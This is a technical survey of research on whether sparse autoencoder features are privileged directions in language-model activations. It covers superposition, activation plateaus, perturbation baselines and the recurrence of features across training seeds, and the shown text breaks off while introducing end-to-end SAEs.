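# Whether sparse autoencoder features are privileged directions in neural network activations

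## Sparse autoencoders and what "privileged" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned list. Many of these directions, called features, look meaningful to people. For example, one may be active on legal terminology and another on DNA sequences. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use these features to describe, monitor and edit models.

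Researchers still dispute whether the directions an SAE finds belong to the network or are one workable description among many. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raised the question in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. They wrote that either models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They stayed agnostic, but thought the appearance of similar features in different models favoured the first answer.

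### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a stack of layers to predict, at each token, which one comes next. After each layer, the state of the computation at a token is a list of d numbers called the activation vector, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, a model common in this research, d is 768; in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. Most SAE experiments take their activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, the vector that stands for the token at the input. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its result back.

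Analyzing an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

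Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a model to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and then recover all 20, with a final step that sets negative values to zero. When the features were dense, the model kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. These features were real because the researchers had built the data from them. They said it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

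The claim about real networks is that an activation x is itself such a sum. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the fⱼ are the underlying feature directions, m is much larger than d, and nearly all the coefficients aⱼ are zero on any one token. Without sparsity the equation would be empty, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same x. With sparsity, the answer can be unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong version. Suppose that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions out of M, that no combination of 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, and that the inputs exercise every combination of K features richly enough. Then any other such dictionary with the same M and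 K is the same one in a different order, and any smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must spend at least 2K features on some input. Under those assumptions features are anything but arbitrary. Whether a trained network satisfies them is an empirical matter, and Peng and colleagues treat it as one.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE tries to find this sum from activations alone. Its encoder turns x into F non-negative numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into an approximation x̂ of the original:

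z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = c + Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. Each of the F entries of z corresponds to a latent, and zᵢ is the activation of latent i on the current token. The column vᵢ of the decoder matrix is the feature direction of latent i, and the F columns form the dictionary. F is usually much larger than d. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. If only latents 1 and 2 are active on a token, at strengths 3 and 1.5, the reconstruction is c + 3v₁ + 1.5v₂. Ablating the first feature sets z₁ to zero, which removes 3v₁.

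Training minimises a loss of the form

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily. Some variants add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the form that Bricken and colleagues used, sets negative entries to zero and adds λ times the sum of all activations to the loss, which removes weak activations but also shrinks strong ones.
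- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest entries on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens, so that one token may use a single latent and another more than 80.
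- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and adds λ times the number of active latents to the loss.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a loophole in the L1 penalty: halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues closed it by fixing the length of each decoder vector vᵢ at one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its vector. One can then rescale the vectors to length one, and the activations to match, without changing the reconstruction. A feature direction is therefore a unit vector, and zᵢ alone gives the feature's strength.

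This loss does not include the language model's predictions, so training ignores a direction's downstream effects. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check on the direction.

### Errors and their cost

Reconstruction is never perfect. The error vector is the difference x̂ − x, and its size depends partly on L0, the average number of features active on a token. A larger L0 usually reduces the error but makes the description less sparse. Bussmann and colleagues used L0 values from 16 to 64, and Korznikov and colleagues used values from 80 to 320.

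Researchers also measure how an error changes the model's predictions, because the error's length alone does not determine its effect on them. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. KL divergence compares whole distributions. If the model's original next-token probabilities are pⱼ and its probabilities after a change are qⱼ, the divergence is Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ). Suppose the correct token has probability 0.5 before and after a change, while two wrong tokens swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Cross-entropy on that token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. A change can even lower cross-entropy by chance, whereas KL divergence is positive whenever the probabilities change.

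To apply these measures to an SAE, Gao and colleagues replace the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs. Doing this in GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents raised the language-modelling loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale, where 0% is the loss with the residual stream set to zero and 100% is the original model's loss. Even a poor reconstruction scores high on this scale, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions.

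### Two senses of "privileged"

In the older sense of the word, a network has a privileged basis if something makes its coordinate axes special. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues give the standard example of an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. This breaks the symmetry between the axes and other directions, and may make features more likely to line up with the axes. The residual stream should not have a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2021 that one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, even though the coordinates would be entirely different.

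Some axes are still special in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which should be 3 if features point in random directions relative to the axes. The measured value was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the activations. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes. They suspected Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales its updates one coordinate at a time, but did not claim to have proved it. Versions of the model trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the special axes were not necessary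 for performance.

A residual stream without preferred axes can still have preferred directions. An SAE feature direction may point anywhere relative to the axes, and it counts as privileged if it has a distinctive effect on the network's output or if training repeatedly leads to it. The rotation argument does not bear on this, because rotating the residual stream and the weights together also rotates the feature direction and leaves its effect unchanged. Outlier coordinates are not by themselves evidence that any SAE feature is privileged.

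The second sense has no settled standard. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda suggests that a piece of geometry should at least differ statistically from the rest of the residual stream before researchers call it privileged. Guda also set aside the direction of the predicted token, took the few remaining directions along which activations varied most between prompts, and scrambled them throughout text generation. On average, the text departed from the original at token 1.17, compared with token 22.86 when Guda scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace. Some of this gap probably reflects a bigger disturbance, because Guda chose the first set of directions for their high variance.

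### Three tests, and why they can disagree

Research on SAE features relies on three kinds of evidence. In the effect test, researchers change an activation along a feature direction, or ablate the feature, and measure how much the loss or the KL divergence changes. For example, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set feature activations to zero or doubled them to test whether models respond to these directions more than expected by chance. In the recurrence test, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed and count the features in one dictionary that have a close match in another, usually defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In the random-direction test, they treat random vectors the same way as features and check whether the features score higher. The result can depend on whether the random vectors are isotropic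 (drawn evenly from all directions) or covariance-matched (drawn so that their spread follows that of real activations).

A direction can have a strong effect and still fail to recur across SAEs. For example, later layers might depend heavily on a four-dimensional subspace in which the activations have no sparse structure. One SAE may cover it with four orthogonal directions, and another with four different orthogonal directions, each at a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 to every direction in the first set. Both sets describe the subspace equally well, but no pair across them reaches a cosine of 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a related pattern in real SAEs, although the features that failed to recur there also had weak individual effects.

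A feature can recur across training runs even if later layers make little use of it, because the SAE loss covers only activations and any pattern common in the data will tend to attract a feature. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are also reproducible. Computing them from the same activations gives the same directions each time, provided no two have equal variance, but this does not prove that the network computes with them. Evidence from a feature's effect on the output also needs a baseline. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so a big rise in the network's loss means little unless random pushes of the same size raise it less. If those random pushes are isotropic, the difference may show only that the features lie along directions in which activations vary, which is also true of random vectors matched to the activations'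 covariance.

Measurements show some of this divergence. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstructions already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Yet for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference dictionary at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. These scores describe whole dictionaries rather than the effect of any single feature, but they show that good functional performance is not a reliable proxy for recurrence. The low overlap between seeds that Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* also does not establish what each feature does. *Carrying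 Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs reach a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test on the output.

### How close random directions come

A cosine of 0.7 is only informative when compared with the cosines between random directions. If one unit vector in d dimensions is fixed and a second is drawn isotropically, we can rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the random vector. The squared coordinates of that vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. For d = 768 that is 0.036, about two degrees from a right angle. This near-orthogonality is also why superposition can represent many more features than there are dimensions.

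A recurrence test keeps the best match out of a whole dictionary, so the relevant chance value is the largest of F cosines. In high dimensions each cosine behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1/√d, and the probability that it exceeds some value t falls roughly as exp(−dt²/2). Among F random vectors, about one should exceed t when F × exp(−dt²/2) = 1, which gives

t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

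With F = 16,384 and d = 768, this is 0.16, slightly above the true average of about 0.14. Dictionary size has little effect because the approximation depends on F only through its logarithm. A million random vectors would raise the figure only to 0.19. A match at 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, so chance alignment between isotropic random vectors cannot explain even one such match.

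However, real activations do not fill their space evenly, and chance matches become more likely as the number of dimensions in use shrinks. If all the directions lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, the typical cosine between two random directions would be 0.14, and the best match among 16,384 random directions would be about 0.5. In 20 dimensions, a random dictionary of that size would contain a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 for nearly every feature.

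## Why feature directions might affect a model more than others

SAE training does not use the language model's output, so any special effect of feature directions on that output must come from how the model's later layers process their input. Theoretical work on computation in superposition gives a reason to expect such an effect. Elhage and colleagues' toy model only had to store and recover features, but a language model also has to compute with its features, and small overlaps that do little harm in storage can build up from layer to layer.

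### Computing with overlapping features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network can do logic on more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and only a few are present on any input. A layer recovers feature k by taking the dot product of the activation with a read-off vector rₖ, which can be the feature direction itself if the directions are nearly orthogonal. Because of interference, the result is rarely exactly 0 or 1. A feature has interference ε if this result stays within ε of the correct value on every input.

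The basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and so is positive only when both features are present. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. Another method uses fewer neurons by connecting each one to a random subset of the features, so that it responds whenever two or more of them are present. The AND of a given pair is then estimated by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons also respond to other features, but averaging keeps the resulting error small as long as few features are present.

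In a deep network, each layer's input contains errors from the layer before, and the total error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer between computing layers, which reduces the interference in the features from ε to ε/c, where c is large. This lets a network of width d run deep circuits on roughly d^1.5 features. For d = 768 that would be about 21,000 features, although the theorem concerns very large networks and ignores logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit (2024) developed a parallel theory in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* and proved the first lower bounds on the complexity of such computation.

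The construction shows that error correction is sufficient for deep computation in superposition, but it does not prove that every network computing in superposition must correct errors this way. It also assumes that features are sparse and binary, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents the AND of every pair of its inputs, so a direction for some combination of concepts can exist even though no later layer uses it. They conclude that researchers should be cautious about assuming a model uses all the features an SAE finds. The theory predicts strong effects only for features that the model uses in its computation.

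### A worked example

A threshold is the simplest way to suppress interference. Hänni and colleagues propose one for SAEs that keeps values larger than ε in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a model's later layers did the same to their own input, with a threshold of 2. Suppose also that activations have d = 768 dimensions and that there are 16,384 features whose read-off vectors are random unit vectors. In the starting activation, the features of interest are inactive, with read-offs of about zero.

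A push of length 2 along one feature direction raises that feature's read-off to the threshold of 2, and any further push turns the feature on. The other read-offs typically change by 2/√768, or 0.07, and the largest of them by about 0.3, so the threshold removes all of these changes. A random push has no read-off vector of its own, and the formula for the largest of many random cosines gives it a cosine of about 0.159 with the closest of the 16,384 read-off vectors. It must therefore reach a length of 2/0.159, or about 12.6, before any read-off crosses the threshold. The formula slightly overestimates this cosine, so the true length is closer to 14. A random push has to be more than six times as long as a push along a feature to turn any feature on.

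Mixtures of features fall in between. If a push divides equally among K orthogonal features, each receives 1/√K of its length, so the push first crosses a threshold at length 2√K. This length is 2.8 for two features and 8.9 for twenty.

Real activations should therefore sit on plateaus, regions where small pushes hardly change the output, because most pushes leave every inactive feature below its threshold. Pushes along true feature directions should move activations off the plateau after a shorter distance than pushes along random directions or mixtures of feature directions. The example covers only initially inactive features. A push can also weaken active features, and a simple threshold does not suppress those changes.

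### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 small. To find plateaus, they ran the model on 10-token passages of web text and took the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. They rotated this activation toward random directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. They then repeated the test starting from synthetic activations drawn from a normal distribution. With real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This is a wide plateau, since a 40-degree rotation moves an activation by about two-thirds of its length. The synthetic activations showed no plateau. To test the second prediction, they compared moving an activation toward other real activations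 with moving it in random directions, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in this test because of a problem with the baseline.

Part of the flatness may come from measuring with KL divergence. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that KL divergence traces a step-like curve even when they change the activations linearly at the very end of the model, where no later layer can correct the change. This is partly because KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so in any smooth model it grows with the square of a small change. When they measured the distance between final-layer activations instead, the curve rose linearly from the start and then turned sharply upward. The contrast between real and synthetic base points is therefore better evidence than the flat stretch alone.

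Even this contrast does not follow directly from thresholds. In the worked example, the largest read-off at a random base point of length 10 is about 1.6, which is too low to turn any feature on. Small pushes do not turn any on either, so the random point also sits on a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their result might mean only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

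A commenter named Lawrence objected more broadly that the results would hold in any model that behaves correctly and represents its features linearly, with or without superposition, so they could not support one theory of superposition over another. Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still required some form of error correction, but conceded that it did not have to be the kind in the superposition models.

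The worked example supports Lawrence on this point. If we remove superposition by replacing the 16,384 overlapping features with 768 orthogonal ones, and keep the threshold at 2, a push along a feature still crosses it at length 2, while a random push now needs a length of about 15. Both predictions still hold because they come from the threshold, so plateaus are weak evidence for superposition. This hardly weakens the case for privileged directions, because a model that applies thresholds to particular directions singles them out, whether or not there are more of them than dimensions.

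Plateaus depend at least partly on training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one real activation to another and measured how far the final activations shifted. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. In trained models, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped near the middle of the path and then levelled off again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly along the path, so the architecture alone does not cause the plateaus. The pattern also depended on the prompts. In the smallest Qwen2 model, prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, which Janiak and colleagues took as a sign that both activations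 lay in the same stable region. They saw similar regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

### Activations assembled from SAE features

If SAE features are the units that later layers use, an artificial activation made from a few of them should also have a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted this for real activations with a couple of SAE features added or subtracted. Giglemiani and colleagues ran a more demanding test by building whole activations from SAE latents at the same early layer of GPT-2 small.

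They built synthetic activations in two main ways, both starting from the latents active on a real activation. The baseline method replaces each latent with one that fires about equally often and gives it the same strength. The structured method also tries to preserve geometry by picking a new strongest latent, then choosing the others so that their cosine similarities to it match those in the original. They made 1,000 pushes toward random activations from each kind of starting point and recorded how early in each push the final-layer activations had moved by a distance of 20.

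Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Structured activations did about as well as random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and baseline activations did worse than either. The SAE's reconstruction of a real activation also had a plateau, so reconstruction error cannot explain why the assembled activations failed. The SAE's dictionary can represent activations with plateaus, but most combinations of its features do not produce one.

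This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which any sparse combination of features is a valid state that later layers protect from noise. SAE latents may not be the model's own units, or the model may protect only the combinations that text produces. Neither recipe controlled for which latents are active together, and the structured activations did not closely match the cosine similarities of real ones. Real combinations are also far from the nearly orthogonal sets in the worked example. On average, about 21 latents were active at once, the strongest supplied 49% of total latent activation, and the mean cosine between active latents was 0.29, about eight times the typical size for random directions.

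Giglemiani and colleagues also used the assembled activations as targets, pushing real activations toward them in 100 steps of fixed length. The output changed fastest at step 41 on average when the target was another real activation, step 43 for structured targets, step 50 for baseline targets and step 52 for random points. Structured targets also lie closer to the starting point than baseline targets, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the geometric relationships between latents matter. When each push covered the full distance to its target in 100 steps, the averages were 52 for real targets, 56 for structured, 57 for baseline and 65 for random points. Targets built from latents chosen completely at random averaged 55. With distance taken into account, directions built from SAE latents still disturb the model sooner than random ones, but preserving the relationships between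 latents adds almost nothing.

### From plateaus to basins

More recent studies have changed the account of what is special about real activations. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) examines where in a model plateaus arise. Its observations and those in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, are mainly responsible.

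Finlayson and colleagues moved activations around circles centred on the origin in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. Real activations lay in basins, regions where the output changed slowly, but so did synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance. Speed at the starting point did not distinguish the two, so low sensitivity alone does not show that an activation is real. This weakens the contrast that Heimersheim and Mendel drew in GPT-2, although the models and measurements differ.

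Along a circle from one real activation to another, the model's output changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between, as if a barrier separated them. Two synthetic activations generally had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Synthetic activations also tended to shrink in the first layers after they were inserted, while real ones grew. Several layers later, the synthetic activations grew at close to the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this gradual recovery as error correction spread over many layers.

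They also used the basins to control a model, pushing its activations on English text toward Chinese. With a tuned push of fixed length, 8.2% of the output on general web text was not Chinese. Choosing each push so that it ended at the bottom of the neighbouring basin reduced this to 6.6%. The basins are therefore relevant to what the model writes. However, they are regions around activations, and a model could have them without any fixed set of directions being special.

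### A test of the second prediction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for special directions by comparing pure pushes with mixtures. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward one direction, toward another and toward blends of the two, and recorded how large each push had to be to leave the plateau. Let a₁ and a₂ be the sizes needed along each direction alone, and let u₁ and u₂ be the two components of a mixed push that is just large enough. They fitted the exponent p in

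(u₁/a₁)ᵖ + (u₂/a₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, a blend works as well as a pure push once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity, and neither direction is special. Independent thresholds, as in the worked example, correspond to an infinite p, and an even blend must then be 41% longer than a pure push. The results were:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (mean difference between prompts that differ in one concept) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
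| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO (optimised for a large downstream effect) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random differences are the strictest control because they inherit the covariance of real activations. SAE features scored above them, so covariance alone does not explain the result. But the SAE evidence comes from only the 33 most active features of a single dictionary, and only the contrastive result has been repeated in five other models.

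The effect is also small. At p = 2.28, a perturbation that blends two SAE features evenly needs to be only about 4% longer than one along a single feature to have the same effect, so later layers do not behave like a set of sharp thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a two-layer toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. This makes their explanation plausible, but the toy network is too different from a language model to show how large the correction should be.

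They also accept that plateaus might come from a general robustness that pulls activations back toward the region where real ones lie, rather than from error correction for individual features. They think the gap between candidate features and controls would still show that the model treats some directions preferentially. However, a high exponent p is not enough to identify a feature. When they searched for directions that maximise p, preliminary results included some that scored high but did not otherwise behave like features.

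## Experiments that perturb activations along feature directions

Researchers test whether a model is especially sensitive to SAE features by moving its activations the same distance along feature directions and along comparison directions, then checking which moves change the output more. Jack Lindsey ran an early version of this test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024. The result depends heavily on the comparison directions, and much of the later work has tried to choose better ones.

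### Ablating and doubling features

Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he sampled tokens on which it was active and multiplied the feature's activation by 0 (ablation) or 2 (doubling). He ran the rest of the model on the changed activation vector and averaged the rise in loss. If the feature has activation z and direction v, ablation moves the activation vector by −zv and doubling moves it by +zv, so both changes have length z. Lindsey gave every comparison perturbation the same length as the corresponding ablation.

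His first comparison used isotropic random directions. He considered this baseline arguably too weak because SAE features probably concentrate in the dimensions where activations vary most, so he added a stronger baseline and several more structured perturbations. He concluded that the results generally supported the idea that SAE features are "levers" with a strong effect on the output, but called them preliminary. The Anthropic team asked readers to treat everything in the update like early experiments shared at a lab meeting.

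*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) cites Lindsey's observation that ablating a feature had a much greater effect than the other perturbations, including doubling it. Ablation and doubling move the activation equally far along the same line, so if the model were simply sensitive to that line, they should do roughly similar damage, at least when the changes are small. The larger effect of ablation suggests that much of its damage comes from removing information the model was using at that token.

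A push in a random direction removes very little of the current activation, because the two are nearly at right angles. Ablating a feature therefore differs from a random push both in using a feature direction and in removing part of the activation instead of adding to it. Doubling the feature's activation also adds, so comparing that with a random push is closer to a test of the direction alone.

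Lindsey also did not compare single features with combinations of features or with directions toward other real activations, as Heimersheim and Mendel noted. The theory of computation in superposition calls for such a comparison.

### Five comparison directions

Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction. In the table below, x is the activation they perturbed. The vectors r, r₁ and r₂ are real activations from other text, while c, c₁ and c₂ are synthetic activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The covariance describes how much activations vary along every direction.

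| Direction | Construction | Subtracts x? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | drawn evenly from all directions | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | c − x | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | no |
| Real difference | r − x | yes |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | no |

The experimenter scales each vector to length one, then multiplies it by the chosen push length. If activations are sums of features, a real mixture is the sum of the many features active on r₁ minus the sum of those active on r₂, and any constant offset cancels. Lee and Heimersheim do not expect the subtracted features to be as meaningful to the model as the added ones.

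The two difference directions have a side effect. Moving x a fraction s of the way toward a target t gives

x + s(t − x) = (1 − s)x + st

so the push weakens x while it introduces t. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations lie 81.59 apart on average. A push of length 41 toward a target at that distance therefore halves the strength of every feature that is active on x and absent from t. A mixture push of the same length leaves x in place and adds something to it, as does a push along an inactive SAE feature. A difference baseline can thus look strong next to a feature direction simply because it erases part of the original activation.

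Lee and Heimersheim's measurements fit this account. Differences changed GPT-2's predictions more than mixtures did, both in the real case and in the covariance-matched case. Lee (2024) reports the same pattern at layer 2 in a longer version of the study on the forum LessWrong, although the gap there was minimal when he measured the distance between final-layer activations instead of KL divergence.

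This baseline problem led Heimersheim to doubt the early evidence for sensitive directions in GPT-2. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that perturbations toward real activations changed the output sooner than perturbations toward covariance-matched synthetic ones. Both subtract the original activation, so the subtraction alone cannot explain the difference. But Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap at layer 6 and found that it almost vanished when they compared the two mixtures, which do not subtract the original activation. Heimersheim and Mendel had noticed that their perturbations dampened active features, but they called the effect slight and left it out of their explanation.

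One possible explanation is where the perturbation ends. Adding a full-length real difference leads exactly to another real activation, for which the model makes a definite and usually different prediction. Adding a covariance-matched difference leads to a synthetic point, and adding a mixture leads to x + r₁ − r₂, which is not a real activation either. If the endpoint explains the original gap, that gap is better evidence for basins around real activations than for special directions.

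Heimersheim and Mendel also tested whether sensitivity peaked locally in the direction toward a real activation. They blended one real target with two synthetic ones in varying proportions and measured how far they had to rotate x before the KL divergence reached 0.5. The pure real target required the smallest rotation. This test has the same weakness, since every blend subtracts x, and it covered only two alternatives in a 768-dimensional space.

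### Why the covariance matters

In GPT-2 small, an isotropic push puts an average of 1/768, or 0.13%, of its squared length on PC1, the first principal component. For a covariance-matched push, the average fraction roughly equals PC1's share of the activation variance. If PC1 accounted for a hypothetical 20% of the variance, the covariance-matched push would put about 154 times as much squared length on it. A model sensitive to PC1 would react far more strongly to the covariance-matched push, even though neither push is based on features.

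A general calculation, which is not in Lee and Heimersheim's paper, shows how far this problem reaches. For a small push of length α along a unit direction u, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½α² uᵀHu

where H is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction at the current activation. Averaging over a collection of directions, chosen independently of that activation, gives

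average KL ≈ ½α² tr(HC)

where C is the average of uuᵀ and describes how the collection spreads over the space. For isotropic directions, C is the identity matrix divided by 768. For covariance-matched directions, it is approximately the covariance matrix, rescaled so that its diagonal sums to one. For an SAE, it comes from the decoder vectors.

The formula depends only on C and H, so a dictionary has the same average effect as a set of random vectors with the same spread. A high average effect from small perturbations therefore cannot show that individual features are special. It may mean only that the dictionary's directions, taken together, tend to lie along sensitive dimensions. Evidence for individual features has to come from larger perturbations, where thresholds can make the approximation fail, or from differences in effect between directions.

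The covariance also depends on which tokens are used to estimate it. GPT-2's activation vector at the first token of a text is far longer than at other tokens. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed every position in their 128-token passages, but do not state whether they included first tokens when they estimated the covariance. As a hypothetical example, if first-token activations all pointed the same way and were 30 times as long as the others, they would create about seven times as much variance as all the other tokens combined, despite being only one token in 128. PC1 would then account for about 88% of the total variance.

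Almost every covariance-matched mixture would then lie close to PC1. About 98% of real mixtures would contain no first token and so would not be biased toward PC1. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiment, the two mixtures had very similar effects, which is indirect evidence that first tokens did not dominate the covariance.

### Feature directions against the better baseline

After setting up the mixture baselines, Lee and Heimersheim tested SAE features in the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using 16,000 passages of web text (about 2 million tokens). For each perturbation, they picked a random feature that was inactive throughout the passage but active on other text, and pushed activations along its decoder direction by lengths from 0 to 101. They then averaged the KL divergence over all tokens. Choosing inactive features avoids the problem with ablation, because the push adds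 a feature rather than removing one.

On average, features from every SAE tested changed the model's predictions more than isotropic directions did, which agrees with Lindsey's finding in a different model. Covariance-matched mixtures also had larger effects than isotropic directions. Features from some SAEs had larger effects than these mixtures, while features from others had smaller ones, depending on the SAE's type and L0.

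Within each type, a lower L0 was associated with a larger effect. Lee generally saw the same pattern for features that were already active in the passage, possibly because an SAE allowed only a few features per token must learn directions that each carry more of the information the model uses. Lee's less favourable explanation is that low-L0 features may just be better aligned with the top principal components, which by the calculation above would be enough to raise their average effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare each dictionary with random directions that have the same spread as its own decoder vectors.

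The experiment therefore leaves the lever interpretation in doubt, because only some dictionaries beat the baseline that takes covariance into account.

Sample size probably doesn't explain the baseline results, because Lee and Heimersheim found the same pattern when they repeated that part of the study on 15 million tokens. Their reliance on averages is a more serious limitation. Different perturbations may leave the activation plateau at different lengths, and averaging their curves makes sharp transitions hard to see. In individual curves, mixtures still generally changed the output more than isotropic directions, but the pattern was less clear.

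### End-to-end SAEs

If ordinary SAEs miss the most influential directions because their training ignores the output, changing the loss should help. End-to-end SAEs, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A second version (e2e+ds) also penalises errors in later layers' activations, which discourages reconstructions that produce the right output through different computations in those layers.

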